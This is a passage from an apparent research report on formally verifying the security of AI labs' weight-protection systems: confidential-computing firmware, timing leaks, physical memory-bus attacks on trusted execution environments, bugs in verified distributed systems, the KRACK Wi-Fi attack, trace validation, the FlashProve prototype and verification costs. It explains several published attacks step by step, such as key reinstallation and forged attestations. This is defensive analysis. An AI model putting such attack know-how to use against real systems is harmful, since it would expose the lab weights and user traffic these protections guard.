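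This right to take memory back rules out noninterference, because a Realm that loses a block can detect the loss when it next tries to use that block. Li and colleagues instead compared the real system with an ideal machine in which every Realm has its own memory and registers. Data can leave a Realm only through shared memory or the registers it uses to make requests. They proved that the real firmware gives every Realm the same results as the ideal machine. To know what the theorem guarantees, a reader has to trust only about 200 of the 20,600 lines of Coq, the ones that define the ideal machine.

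The proof covers about 4,300 lines of C and assembly, apart from some 600 lines of start-up code. It also leaves out the cryptographic library used for attestation. The work found several bugs. In one, the firmware did not clear certain registers when it returned to the hypervisor, so they could still hold a Realm's data. A proof about the C code alone would probably have missed this, because registers are not visible in C. Another bug let the hypervisor prepare two blocks for the same Realm address and swap one for the other, so a Realm's data could change without the Realm having changed it.

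Li and colleagues verified an early prototype before any CCA hardware existed, and Arm has continued the work on later versions with its own methods. *A Verification Methodology for the Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture* (Fox, Stockwell and colleagues, mostly at Arm and Amazon, 2023) describes a mix of theorem proving, model checking and tests of concurrent behaviour, which Arm's product teams have adopted. *Verification of the Realm Management Monitor ABI* (Vafeiadi Bila, 2024) reports that Arm proved an invariant of the written specification in the proof assistant HOL4, and used CBMC, a bounded model checker for C, to check the reference code against the specification. In *Verifying components of Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC* (2024), Wu, Xiong and colleagues applied a second checker, ESBMC, to the firmware because a single tool may miss bugs.

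For AI, the important gap is in device support. *RealmEye* (2026) notes that AI inference increasingly relies on accelerators that CCA does not natively cover. Vafeiadi Bila's list of current and future work includes 19 new commands for assigning a device to a Realm, and a lab would need something like these to give a Realm an accelerator.

### Leaks through timing

Li and colleagues leave side-channel attacks to other defences. Spectre, an attack disclosed in 2018, showed why this omission matters for almost every proof about software. To save time, a processor guesses which way a program will branch and runs ahead. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, and most processor models treat the discarded instructions as if they had never run. But those instructions may have loaded data into the cache, which makes later accesses to that data faster. An attacker who measures the difference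 can infer secrets the program was never supposed to read. In a noninterference proof, two runs with different secrets look identical because the model has no cache and no clock.

Chip makers largely leave this problem to programmers. AMD's *TDXRay* responds to a research tool that lets a host trace which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine uses. AMD considers such techniques known and out of scope for SEV-SNP, its equivalent of TDX, and recommends constant-time code, which is practical for code that handles keys. Multiplying large matrices usually accesses the same addresses whatever the weights are, so a lab's keys are probably more exposed to these leaks than its weights.

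Researchers have begun to put timing into the hardware model through *leakage contracts*. A contract lists everything that a program's timing may reveal, for example the addresses it accesses and the branches it takes. The circuit has to satisfy this condition for any two secrets:

```
if    leaks(program, secret 1)  = leaks(program, secret 2)
then  timing(program, secret 1) = timing(program, secret 2)
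```

A checker compares two copies of the circuit and tries to prove that their timing can differ only if the listed leaks differ. Proofs for constant-time cryptographic code show that those leaks, the addresses and branches, don't depend on the secret. Together, the two proofs show that the timing doesn't depend on the secret either.

Researchers at the IMDEA Software Institute, Saarland University and elsewhere have proved such contracts for small open-source cores, including Ibex. Others have verified a design that decrypts secrets only inside a small hardware unit that runs no software. Server processors are far larger, and their contracts would also have to list what discarded instructions reveal, which makes safe software harder to write. Intel and Arm publish lists of instructions whose timing doesn't depend on their data. These lists work like partial contracts but have no public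 proof.

### Attackers who can open the server

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on the encrypted memory that trusted execution environments use. All three require physical access to a server.

| Attack | Affected protection | Assumption it broke |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Someone who sees only encrypted memory learns nothing about its contents |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Each address leads to its own place in memory, so nobody can reach protected data through another address |
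| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Newer memory is too hard to observe, and a valid attestation proves that the protection is real |

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit *deterministic* encryption, which always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can recognise repetitions. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel's earlier design for ordinary PCs did not have this weakness, and that Intel accepted it to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

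TEE.fail does the most damage to key release. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that counted as fully up to date, and could then sign reports for machines with no protection. A key service would accept such a report and send the key for the weights. The protocol's proofs would still be correct, but their assumption that the hardware's signing key is secret would be false. The researchers also passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own and ran GPU workloads unprotected.

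The makers replied that physical attacks were out of scope. Intel said that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering by someone with physical access. It pointed to an integrity mode on newer processors that helps against attacks like Battering RAM, but in *TEE.fail* (2025) it said its position had not changed. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations.

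The reply is a fair description of the products. Both companies had already published these limits, and Chuang and colleagues agree that server enclaves rely on the data centre's operator for physical security. But a lab that rents servers uses enclaves largely to keep its weights from that operator, whose technicians can open the machines. RAND's scale counts insiders among the attackers from SL3 upward, and a state could recruit a technician or intercept a server on its way to the data centre. The hardware for Battering RAM costs under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, and Chuang and colleagues needed less than $1,000 for their attack.

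Makers can also defend against attacks outside their stated scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access and falls outside the threat model, but AMD released fixes anyway. For TEE.fail, Intel told the researchers that an update to the processor's built-in code cannot change the memory encryption.

A lab can limit the damage by releasing keys only to processors that it knows are in a secure building. A forged report from a machine that an attacker bought elsewhere would then fail. This doesn't protect against an insider who attacks an approved machine. IFP, a think tank, proposes enclosures for AI chips that erase the secrets inside when someone tampers with them. It estimates that these and related hardware would need about three years and $30 million of development before industry could take over.

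## Does a proof still hold for the system that runs?

A proof holds for a running system only while the specification rules out what people wanted ruled out, the code behaves like the model, the unverified software around the code behaves as the proof assumed, and none of these has changed since the proof was completed. Researchers have found each kind of failure in systems whose proofs were correct. Their evidence comes mostly from research prototypes, the Wi-Fi standard and one Microsoft product. The main example from an AI lab is a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026.

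The two-person rule for releasing weights could fail in all four ways, even after the repair that ties approvals to the current version. Its invariant requires both people to have approved whatever the service released, but doesn't limit how often the service may send it. If a programmer removed the release step's condition that nothing has been sent yet, the service could send the weights twice without violating the invariant. The code might also compare the approvals with a version number it read a minute ago, while the model always uses the current one. A message library could mix up two requests, so that the service counts B's approval of one toward the other. A year later, someone could add a button that releases ten requests at once and forget to call the verified check.

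### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The best study of these failures is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). It covers three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several servers consistent and have machine-checked proofs about their code as well as their design. The researchers read the code, specifications and documentation, listed the assumptions they found, and tested those assumptions with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and made the operating system return errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also checked for bugs known from unverified systems.

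They found 16 bugs:

| System | Code around the verified part | Verification tools | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching for bugs and looked for protocol bugs in particular, but none of the bugs they found was in the protocols that keep the copies consistent. Mature unverified systems have many such bugs, so this is good evidence that the proofs worked, though it covers only three prototypes.

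The 11 bugs in the first column were in the *shim layer*, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Five concerned communication, three disk operations and three resource limits. Most made servers crash or hang, but some would matter for security. Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks, and did not distinguish these from the spaces and line breaks in a client's own text, so a client could hide a second command inside the first and the server would carry out both. In an approval service, a bug like this might let someone who is allowed to comment on a request approve it.

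Another Verdi bug appeared after a restart. If the server failed to open its saved snapshot of earlier operations for any reason, such as too many open files, it treated the snapshot as missing and answered requests as if those operations had never happened. If one of them had revoked somebody's access, that person could have regained it.

One crash came from code that Verdi's developers had generated from the verified source. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing entries called itself so many times that it ran out of stack memory. The function's logic was correct, but the proof assumed unlimited memory.

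The two specification bugs did no harm to the servers, but either could have let a broken program pass verification. IronFleet's code ignores duplicate requests because networks sometimes deliver a message twice and clients resend messages that seem lost. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this feature, and the code still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known the specification did not cover duplicates, and that their definition of correctness did not require it to. They added a comment to the code saying so. Someone who had read only that IronFleet was verified could easily have assumed that the proof covered duplicates.

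Chapar's specification bug was simpler. In an example program, one user uploads a photo and then a post announcing it, and anyone who sees the post should also see the photo. The check ran only if the post was there, but it then tested for the post again instead of the photo, so it could never fail.

Two of the three tool bugs could make IronFleet's verification framework report that an incorrect program was correct. Proof assistants can have such bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a bogus proof of the theorem because of a flaw in all stable versions up to 4.33.1. The first test release of version 4.34 fixes the flaw.

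The shim layers, specifications and helper scripts usually came to a few hundred lines, a tiny share of the trusted computing base and few enough to test thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only these parts and detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It also breaks the verified code on purpose and checks whether the proof fails. If the proof still passes, the specification is probably incomplete. The same experiment on the two-person rule would show that the invariant allows a second release.

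Verified cryptographic libraries show a similar pattern: Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) lists a flaw in an unverified wrapper around verified code.

### What the Wi-Fi proof left out

In 2005, Changhua He, John Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford proved the security of the handshake that protects most Wi-Fi connections. Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, which let attackers decrypt traffic by exploiting the same handshake, even though the proof contained no error.

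The handshake has four messages. In the first two, the access point and a phone exchange random numbers, from which both compute a session key. In the third, the access point confirms the key, and the phone then installs it and starts encrypting. The phone sends the fourth to acknowledge the third. If the fourth gets lost, the access point sends the third again.

Each encrypted packet's number serves as its nonce, so the phone must never use it twice with one key. The standard told the phone to install the key whenever the third message arrived, and installing a key set the packet number back to its starting value. So the attacker blocks the fourth message and waits:

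1. The phone receives message 3, installs the key and encrypts packet 1.
2. The access point gets no reply and sends message 3 again.
3. The phone installs the same key again and resets the counter.
4. The phone encrypts a different packet, also as number 1.

The cipher combines each packet with a stream of bits that depends only on the key and the packet number. Both packets therefore use the same stream, which cancels out when the attacker combines them:

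```
encrypted 1 XOR encrypted 2 = packet 1 XOR packet 2
```

An attacker who knows or can guess the first packet can calculate the second.

The Stanford proof showed that the key stays secret and that each side knows who the other is. Both are still true during KRACK, because the attacker never learns the key and never impersonates anyone. But the model ended when the two sides agreed on the key and left out its installation, so it could not show what happens when a phone installs the same key twice. If the model had included installation and a packet counter, checking that no number is used twice with one key would have produced the four steps above as a counterexample. Cas Cremers and two colleagues built a model with this level of detail in 2020 and proved that the repaired protocol resists the attack.

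A lab could make the same mistake when it releases keys. Suppose an enclave requests its key again after a lost reply, and restarts its message counter each time it loads a key. The key still goes only to approved software, as the lab has proved, but the enclave reuses message numbers with the same key, as the phone did.

### Checking logs against the design

Fonseca and colleagues studied systems with proofs about their code. Most companies that use TLA+ have only a checked design, and programmers write the code separately. *Trace validation* compares the code with the design. Engineers make the program log its important steps, then use a model checker to determine whether the design allows the logged sequence of steps.

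Suppose the two-person service writes this log:

```
approve  A  version=1
approve  B  version=1
edit        version=2
release     version=2
```

The checker compares each line with the repaired design. After the third line, the current version is 2, but both approvals are for version 1. The design allows a release only if the approvals match the current version, so it does not permit the release on the fourth line, and the check fails. The programmer evidently implemented the old, flawed rule.

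Logs rarely record everything. If this one left out edits, the checker could try adding an edit wherever the design allows one. The log passes if at least one way of filling the gaps gives a history that the design allows. In set notation, *T* ∩ *S* must not be empty, where *T* is the set of histories that fit the log and *S* is the set that the design allows.

In 2020, Jesse Davis and colleagues at MongoDB, a database company, had mixed results when they tried to check logs from the part of their database that copies data between servers against its specification. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, credit them with finding a significant bug. They also report that it was hard to log a consistent picture of the program's state, and that one step in the design often corresponded to several in the code, or the reverse.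 The MongoDB engineers concluded that the method was impractical with a specification as abstract as theirs. They did much better on another product, where they used the specification to generate tests for the code.

Howard and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, think both difficulties can be solved. They worked on the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which runs Microsoft's Azure Confidential Ledger, a record meant to be impossible to alter. CCF's servers run in trusted execution environments, and each keeps a copy of the same log. One server leads, and an entry counts as *committed* when a majority of servers have it. A lab could record its approvals and revocations in such a system, and would need to know that a committed entry never disappears.

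CCF's protocol began as Raft, a well-studied design with an existing TLA+ model. Its developers changed it so much that they regarded the result as an unproven algorithm. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes this as a common problem, since formal specifications rarely cover everything a product needs. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but CCF's history supports it.

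The team added 15 logging statements and ran 13 existing test scenarios, with simulated delays and lost messages. It dealt with the mismatch in step size by letting the checker join two steps of the design into one, and it let the checker assume lost messages that the log did not mention. Together with model checking, this work exposed six serious bugs:

| Bug | Possible result | How the team found it |
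|---|---|---|
| CCF counted votes from the old and new sets of servers together | Two leaders at once | 48 hours of exhaustive model checking on 128 cores |
| A leader skipped a check on entries from earlier leaders | Committed entries could be lost | Comparing the code with the model |
| A refusal from another server could change the leader's count of committed entries | The leader commits an entry too early | Trace validation, then simulation |
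| A server reacted wrongly to a message triggered by an outdated refusal | It deletes committed entries | Trace validation |
| A server confirmed entries beyond the ones it had just received | The leader relies on entries that may not match | Trace validation, while investigating the bug above |
| A server being retired stopped responding too early | The service stops permanently | Simulation, after the team had made the model more accurate |

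The third bug shows how the methods work together. After a refusal, the code lowered a number that the model kept constant, so a log failed to match the model. That difference could have been harmless. The team changed one line of the model to match the code and ran random simulations, which found a sequence of 34 states that broke one of the main safety properties. An engineer turned that sequence into an ordinary test, and the code failed in the same way.

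Existing tests had triggered the fourth bug, but they passed because none of them checked for that error at the right moment. Trace validation compares every logged step with the design, so it caught the deletion without a special check.

The second bug took two attempts to fix. The first fix passed every test, and the team merged it. Months later, the team had to model that part of the code more accurately for trace validation, and a simulation then showed that the fix was unsafe. Howard and colleagues say it was luck that the fix had caused no incident in production. The team fixed all six bugs before any customer noticed them.

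The logging took about a day. The first set of trace checks took about two engineer-months, spread over four months, and much of that time went into improving the model checker itself. One improvement, stopping the search as soon as it found a single matching history, cut one check from about an hour to less than a second. The second set, which covers what customers can observe, took about one engineer-week, and the CCF developers did almost all of it without the formal methods expert.

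These results come from a team reporting on its own work, and trace validation is still a kind of testing that covers only the runs engineers log. CCF turns this logging off in production, so the checks cover test runs but not customers' traffic. The main checks also recorded the length of each server's log but not its contents, so they could miss a bug that corrupted an entry without changing the log's length. Cedar's differential testing is also limited to the cases that are run.

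### Proving the code itself

A proof about the code shows that the code follows the design in every run, including runs that nobody thought to test. Anvil, a framework that Xudong Sun and colleagues presented in 2024, supports such proofs for Kubernetes *controllers*. A controller is a program that repeatedly compares a cluster's actual state with the state an administrator has asked for, and acts to make them match. Controllers must cope with crashes and with changes that other programs make at the same time, and some get stuck permanently after a badly timed crash.

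Sun and colleagues wrote three Kubernetes controllers in Rust to manage ZooKeeper, RabbitMQ and Fluent Bit. Using a verifier for Rust code, they proved that each controller has a property called *eventually stable reconciliation*, which means that if the administrator stops changing the request, the controller eventually brings the cluster to the requested state and keeps it there. The controllers match widely used unverified controllers in features and speed, and unlike many verified prototypes, they can run on ordinary Kubernetes clusters.

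With this approach, somebody has to rewrite the program in a form the verifier can handle, with a proof several times as long as the code. Microsoft rejected this for CCF, which already had 63,000 lines of C++. Howard and colleagues also say they know of no use of IronFleet or Verdi outside universities.

Anvil's proofs still depend on a model of how Kubernetes behaves, the verifier, and the code that communicates with the cluster. Fonseca and colleagues found their bugs in these places. A controller could also satisfy the proved property, by reaching the requested state and staying there, but expose the weight servers along the way. For example, it could delete the old firewall rules a minute before adding the new ones. For controllers near its weights, a lab would also need a safety property, such as that the servers always have a rule blocking unapproved addresses.

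### FlashProve's three versions

FlashProve proves which AI model produced a reply. A provider first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, then attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone can check the proof against the fingerprint without seeing the weights. A customer could detect a cheaper substitute, and an outside evaluator could confirm that the model it tested is the one the public gets. A lab could also use it to detect that someone has taken over a server and is altering replies.

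Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and used Lean to prove three properties of the protocol. An honest provider's proofs pass, a provider cannot get a false claim accepted (except with a tiny probability), and the proofs reveal nothing about the weights. But the system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and the code that runs, and the team does not promise that the three match, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A person has to compare the Lean statements with the paper, and Anthropic supplies a visual tool to help.

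Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* estimates that someone may have to audit a thousand lines of Lean for a complete cryptographic protocol, because no proof can show that a formal statement means what its author intended. The auditor also has to look for *axioms*, which Lean accepts without proof. If one of them contradicts the rest, Lean can prove anything. The Ethereum Foundation examined the published Lean proofs for SP1, Succinct's system for proving that a program ran correctly, and found four explicit axioms. One simply states that a particular processor interface is switched off.

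FlashProve has two programs for checking proofs. The slow one is written in Lean, and Anthropic has proved that it accepts only claims covered by the theorem. The fast one is written in C++ and is meant for everyday use. It has no such guarantee, but the two programs agreed on every test proof. This arrangement is sensible because anyone who doubts an important result can check it with the slow program.

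The program that creates the proofs is not formally verified. A bug in it can't make the slow checker accept a false claim, because the theorem also covers dishonest providers. But a bug could leak information about the weights, because keeping them secret depends on the program following the protocol. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) mentions that the time it takes to create a proof might also depend on the weights, another possible leak that Anthropic left for later. A lab that cares most about theft should examine this program first.

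The proof also covers a slightly different model from the one that customers normally use. FlashProve uses whole-number arithmetic and always selects tokens in a fixed way, while ordinary services use floating-point numbers and often choose tokens partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. A provider would therefore have to change how it generates replies before it could prove them exactly. The mismatches don't mean that anyone swapped the model. Creating a proof takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally, and Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its products.

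### What to recheck, and when

A lab that deploys new code every day can't repeat every proof every day, and it doesn't need to. What it has to repeat depends on what changed:

| What changed | What to recheck | When |
|---|---|---|
| An access rule, role or firewall rule | The solver's queries about who can read the weights and where data can go | Before the rule takes effect |
| Group members, cables or machines | The same queries, with current data | At least daily |
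| Code of a service with a checked design | Logs from its tests against the model, plus a short simulation | Before every merge |
| Code with its own proof | The proof | Before every merge |
| The design, such as a new message or step | The model and its invariants, with a search as exhaustive as possible | Before anyone writes the code |
| A library, operating system, compiler or chip | The assumptions that the proofs make about it, and the shim layer | Before the upgrade |
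| The proof tool | All important proofs, with the corrected version | When someone reports a bug that lets false proofs through |
| The purpose, such as a new group of users | The specification | Before the new use begins |

The checks in the first four rows can run automatically. CCF's developers merge about 16 changes a week and release a new version every 11 days on average, so they put the checks into the system that tests every change. Exhaustive model checking was too slow for that except with very tight limits, so they ran random simulation for a fixed time instead. A lab could do the same for each change and run a longer search overnight.

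Someone who did not write the specification should read it and try to describe a theft that it permits. The lab can also delete one protective line of code at a time and confirm that a check fails each time. This second test would have exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification, but not the one in the Wi-Fi proof, because the missing step was never in the model.

Keeping a proof valid for the running system is easier if the verified parts rarely change. A release service or key loader can stay the same for months while researchers rewrite their training code every day. The lab can also configure its key service to release a key only to programs whose measurements match builds that passed every check, so a build that skipped the checks can't get the key. But this protects only the measured software, so changes to firewall rules or research group membership need separate checks.

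Urgent repairs are the hardest case, because engineers are changing code they recently found to be wrong and have the least time to check the change. CCF's first fix passed all its tests before it went in, but it was unsafe. If a lab has to deploy a fix to its approval service within an hour, it could suspend all releases of weights until the longer checks finish.

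## What does verification cost, and where does it stop scaling?

Proving code correct has typically taken several person-years for a few thousand lines, and nobody has published such a proof for software as large as Linux or Kubernetes. Checking an access policy or a set of network rules takes far less effort, because a solver automates most of the work. Nearly all the figures on effort come from cloud providers and universities, not from AI labs.

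### What the largest proofs cost

The usual reference point is the microkernel seL4. In 2009 it had about 8,700 lines of C, and its developers estimated that the proof took about 20 person-years. Roughly 9 of those went into tools and proof libraries, and 11 into the proof specific to seL4. The often-quoted figure of 25 person-years, from Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, also covers designing, documenting and writing the kernel.

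Other developers have since published their own figures. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how Amazon rebuilt the engine that decides access requests for more than 200 AWS services. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. *Project Everest* (2025) reviews the programme that produced the cryptographic library HACL*. For CompCert, a verified C compiler, the line counts come from Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, and the effort figure comes from the essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, so they may describe different versions. The seL4 and CompCert rows describe older projects, and today's tools are better.

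| Project | Code | Proof | Effort | What the developers proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines | About 200,000 lines | About 20 person-years | The C code does only what its specification allows, on one core |
| CompCert (early version) | About 6,000 lines | About 32,000 lines | 6 person-years | Compiled programs behave as their source code requires |
| Arm's Realm firmware (2022 prototype) | About 4,300 lines | 20,600 lines | Not stated | Each Realm gets the results it would get on a machine of its own |
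| AWS authorization engine (2024) | 2,751 lines | 11,570 lines, with the specification | Four years, team size not stated | Every decision matches the specification |
| HACL* (2025 figures) | 135,000 generated lines | 245,000 lines, with the source code | Not stated | Correct results and memory safety |
| Nitro Isolation Engine (2026) | Not stated | About 330,000 lines, with the models | Not stated | Correctness, confidentiality and integrity for the core functions |
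| xv6 (2026) | 6,657 lines | About 1.6 million lines | 102 days, with AI agents | The kernel keeps its invariants on several cores, and certain commands print only permitted output |

Proof length is a poor guide to difficulty. seL4 has about 23 lines of proof for each line of code, the AWS engine about 4 and xv6 about 240. Amazon's engineers had less to write by hand because they used Dafny, a language whose verifier passes most steps to an SMT solver. The xv6 proof covers individual machine instructions, and since AI agents wrote most of it, nobody had much reason to keep it short. HACL* needs fewer than two lines of source per line of output because its developers often prove one general version of an algorithm and generate several specialised ones from it.

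Proof may also take less than half of the effort. Chakarov and colleagues spent a third of theirs on the specification, code and proofs together, a third on a compiler that turns Dafny into Java that ordinary engineers can read, and a third on testing.

### From seL4 to a million lines

Dividing 20 person-years by 8,700 lines gives about 2.3 person-years per thousand lines. At that rate, other software that an AI lab might depend on would cost:

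| Software | Approximate size | Person-years at seL4's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 50,000 lines | 115 |
| KVM, the hypervisor in Linux | 150,000 lines | 345 |
| A system of a million lines | 1 million lines | 2,300 |
| Linux | 40 million lines | 92,000 |

The sizes of Firecracker, KVM and Linux come from the essay on cyber resilience. Kubernetes and a modern GPU driver probably belong in the third row or above it.

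The essay itself expects verification to take much more effort. It relies on *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015), which found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. The essay argues that if specifications grow in proportion to code, effort grows with the square of the code's length. A million lines would then take about 200,000 person-years. The essay sets the ceiling for a huge project at 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the work that had gone into writing Linux, and concludes that without AI, the limit is somewhere around 100,000 lines.

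That conclusion goes further than the evidence. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, the study measured 15,018 separate *lemmas*, the small results from which a large proof is built. A program twice as long might need twice as many lemmas of the same size, which would only double the work.

How verification effort grows with system size depends largely on shared state. If a system has 20 operations and 30 invariants, the proof must show that every operation preserves every invariant, which takes 600 checks. If the system grows to 40 operations and 60 invariants, it takes 2,400. But if the new half is a separate program that shares no state with the old one, each half needs 600 checks, for a total of 1,200. seL4 has more than 150 invariants, and establishing them took about 80 percent of the effort in the first and larger stage of its proof.

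The simple rate of 2.3 person-years per thousand lines can also be too high. It includes building tools that a second project could reuse, and Heiser (2009), one of seL4's leaders, estimated that verifying a similar kernel would take 6 person-years. That is about 0.7 person-years per thousand lines, or 690 for a million. Code takes even less effort to verify when engineers write it with a proof in mind, which is why AWS designed the Nitro Isolation Engine that way from the start.

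Verification takes more work when the code already exists. Amazon's engineers first considered proving the old Java authorization engine correct, but the available tools did not handle its exceptions and changing shared data well, so they wrote a new engine. Old C code has macros, inline assembly and complicated build systems, and a verifier has to handle all of them before anyone can start a proof. Engineers on an earlier project to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V, which had about 100,000 lines and ran on several cores, did not adapt the code to make verification easier. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) reports that they needed up to three lines of annotation per line of code, and argues that writing specifications had become the bottleneck.

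Concurrency also looks like less of a barrier than it once did. The essay on cyber resilience says that the multicore version of seL4 remains unverified because researchers lack a framework for such proofs. The xv6 result weakens that explanation. xv6 runs on several cores, accepts interrupts while kernel code is running, and lets devices write to memory directly. It also was not designed for verification. However, Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not prove noninterference.

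### What each method runs out of

The solvers behind policy and network checks time out on a few hard queries, and a faster computer may not help. Model checkers are limited by state explosion, where the number of system states becomes too large to explore.

Human labour is the first limit on scaling proofs about code. Verifiers such as Dafny save labour by using solvers, but this makes the proofs unstable. To use a statement about *all* values, the solver has to pick by heuristic which particular values to try, and its choice depends on exactly how the formula is written. Renaming a variable or reordering two assertions can therefore break a working proof. Donaldson reports that on AWS's authorization engine, this problem grew with the code until it delayed deployments. Cedar's developers moved their proofs from Dafny to Lean partly for this reason. Lean proofs spell out more of the argument,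 so they take longer to write but break less often when a tool changes.

Computing power is a smaller problem than staffing. A full build of Project Everest's software takes two hours on one server, checking about 1.3 million lines and sending about 66,000 queries to a solver. The project began in 2016, when 25 researchers and engineers had agreed to take part, and aimed to verify all of TLS. Nine years later, its proof of the TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up a connection, was still unfinished. The team had a detailed proof on paper, but its priorities shifted before anyone could transfer that proof to the code.

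Specialists are scarce for every method, and dividing the work among them is difficult. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, lists bringing in new proof engineers among the main challenges of large verification projects. Donaldson points out that one person's small change to the code can break another person's proof. Managers therefore can't simply add people to finish faster, although the person-year figures might suggest that they can.

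### When the code changes

The seL4 developers recorded what several changes cost them:

| Change to seL4 | Work to re-verify it |
|---|---|
| Small optimisations that leave behaviour the same | Little, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A system call that combines several existing ones | Less than a person-week, after one day to design and write it |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 1.5 to 2 person-years, after several person-months to design and write them |
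| Reply capabilities | About one person-year |

Adding reply capabilities to the kernel affected less than 5 percent of the code but took 17 percent as much effort as the original proof. A reply capability is a permission to answer one message, which the kernel creates and deletes as needed. Many existing invariants relied on the kernel creating and deleting capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, so the developers had to repair those invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

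A lab's approval service could have the same problem. Adding an "emergency grant" that lets one manager approve a request alone might take ten lines of code, but it would break every part of the proof that relies on each grant having two approvals.

Amazon's experience was better. When its engineers make the authorization engine faster, they prove that the new code still meets the old specification. When they add a feature, they first prove that the new specification leaves authorization decisions for existing customers unchanged. Chakarov and colleagues say they have made changes quickly this way since the launch in 2024, although they don't compare the time per change with the old engine's. Amazon probably fared better than the seL4 project because an authorization engine takes in a request and some policies, returns an answer and stores nothing afterwards, so it has few invariants that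 a new feature could break.

In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Dodds, Launchbury and Magill want ordinary engineers to be able to maintain proofs. That would require tools that automatically repair most trivial breakages and sort the rest for an expert. Their company, Galois, sells formal methods work and would benefit from such tools.

### Working within the limits

The most effective way to reduce verification effort is to verify less code. KVM has about 150,000 lines, but SeKVM's trusted core has about 3,800. At seL4's rate, verifying the core would take about 9 person-years, compared with 345 for all of KVM. This works only if the remaining code cannot affect isolation.

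Engineers can also verify components separately and combine the results. Suppose they prove that an approval service sends a release order only after two people approve, and that a key service hands out a key only when it receives a release order. To conclude that no key goes out without two approvals, they must also prove that only the approval service can send release orders. If a backup script can write to the same message queue, it can send an order too, and a key can go out without two approvals even though both proofs are correct.

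Composition saves the most work when components have small interfaces that rarely change. According to an seL4 experience report that Donaldson quotes, such interfaces are rare in practice. For example, if the approval service starts putting an expiry time in its orders, engineers have to revise the proofs on both sides of the interface.

AWS verified the modules of the Nitro Isolation Engine one at a time and then composed the results, according to slides from AWS (2026). The main proof is in Isabelle/HOL, but AWS used two other tools, Iris and Verus, for the locks that coordinate processor cores, according to Mulligan. When a project uses several tools, a person has to confirm that the property proved in one matches the property assumed in another.

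A weaker property can take much less work to verify. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) proves that LFI, a sandbox that inspects a program's machine code before running it, accepts no program that can read memory outside its own region. Earlier versions of LFI didn't guarantee this, because the developers hadn't realised that some permitted instructions could change registers in unexpected ways. The developers wrote only about 20 lines of invariant by hand, and software did the rest. They could do this because they designed the sandbox and the proof method together, and because the property doesn't depend on what the sandboxed program is supposed to do.

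Donaldson's own tool, GPUVerify, also aims at a single property. It looks for *data races* in GPU programs, where two threads use the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing fixes the order. A GPU program may have thousands of threads, but a race needs only two, so GPUVerify checks two arbitrary threads and assumes that the others might write anything to shared memory. If those two can't race under that assumption, no two threads in the program can. The assumption causes false alarms when a program is safe only because of what the other threads actually write. GPUVerify handled most of the programs in the benchmark collections that Donaldson's team tried, but it doesn't show that a program computes the right answer.

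Code generators spread the work of a proof over many programs. An engineer describes a message format, and Project Everest's EverParse generates verified C code to read it. Since 2021, Microsoft's Azure cloud has used such code to check the outer headers of every message that passes through its virtual networks. This protects the host from malformed messages that a hostile virtual machine might send, although most of the networking software around the parser is unverified. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) proposes generating code and proof together for the larger programs that run on seL4.

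### Would the money buy more security elsewhere?

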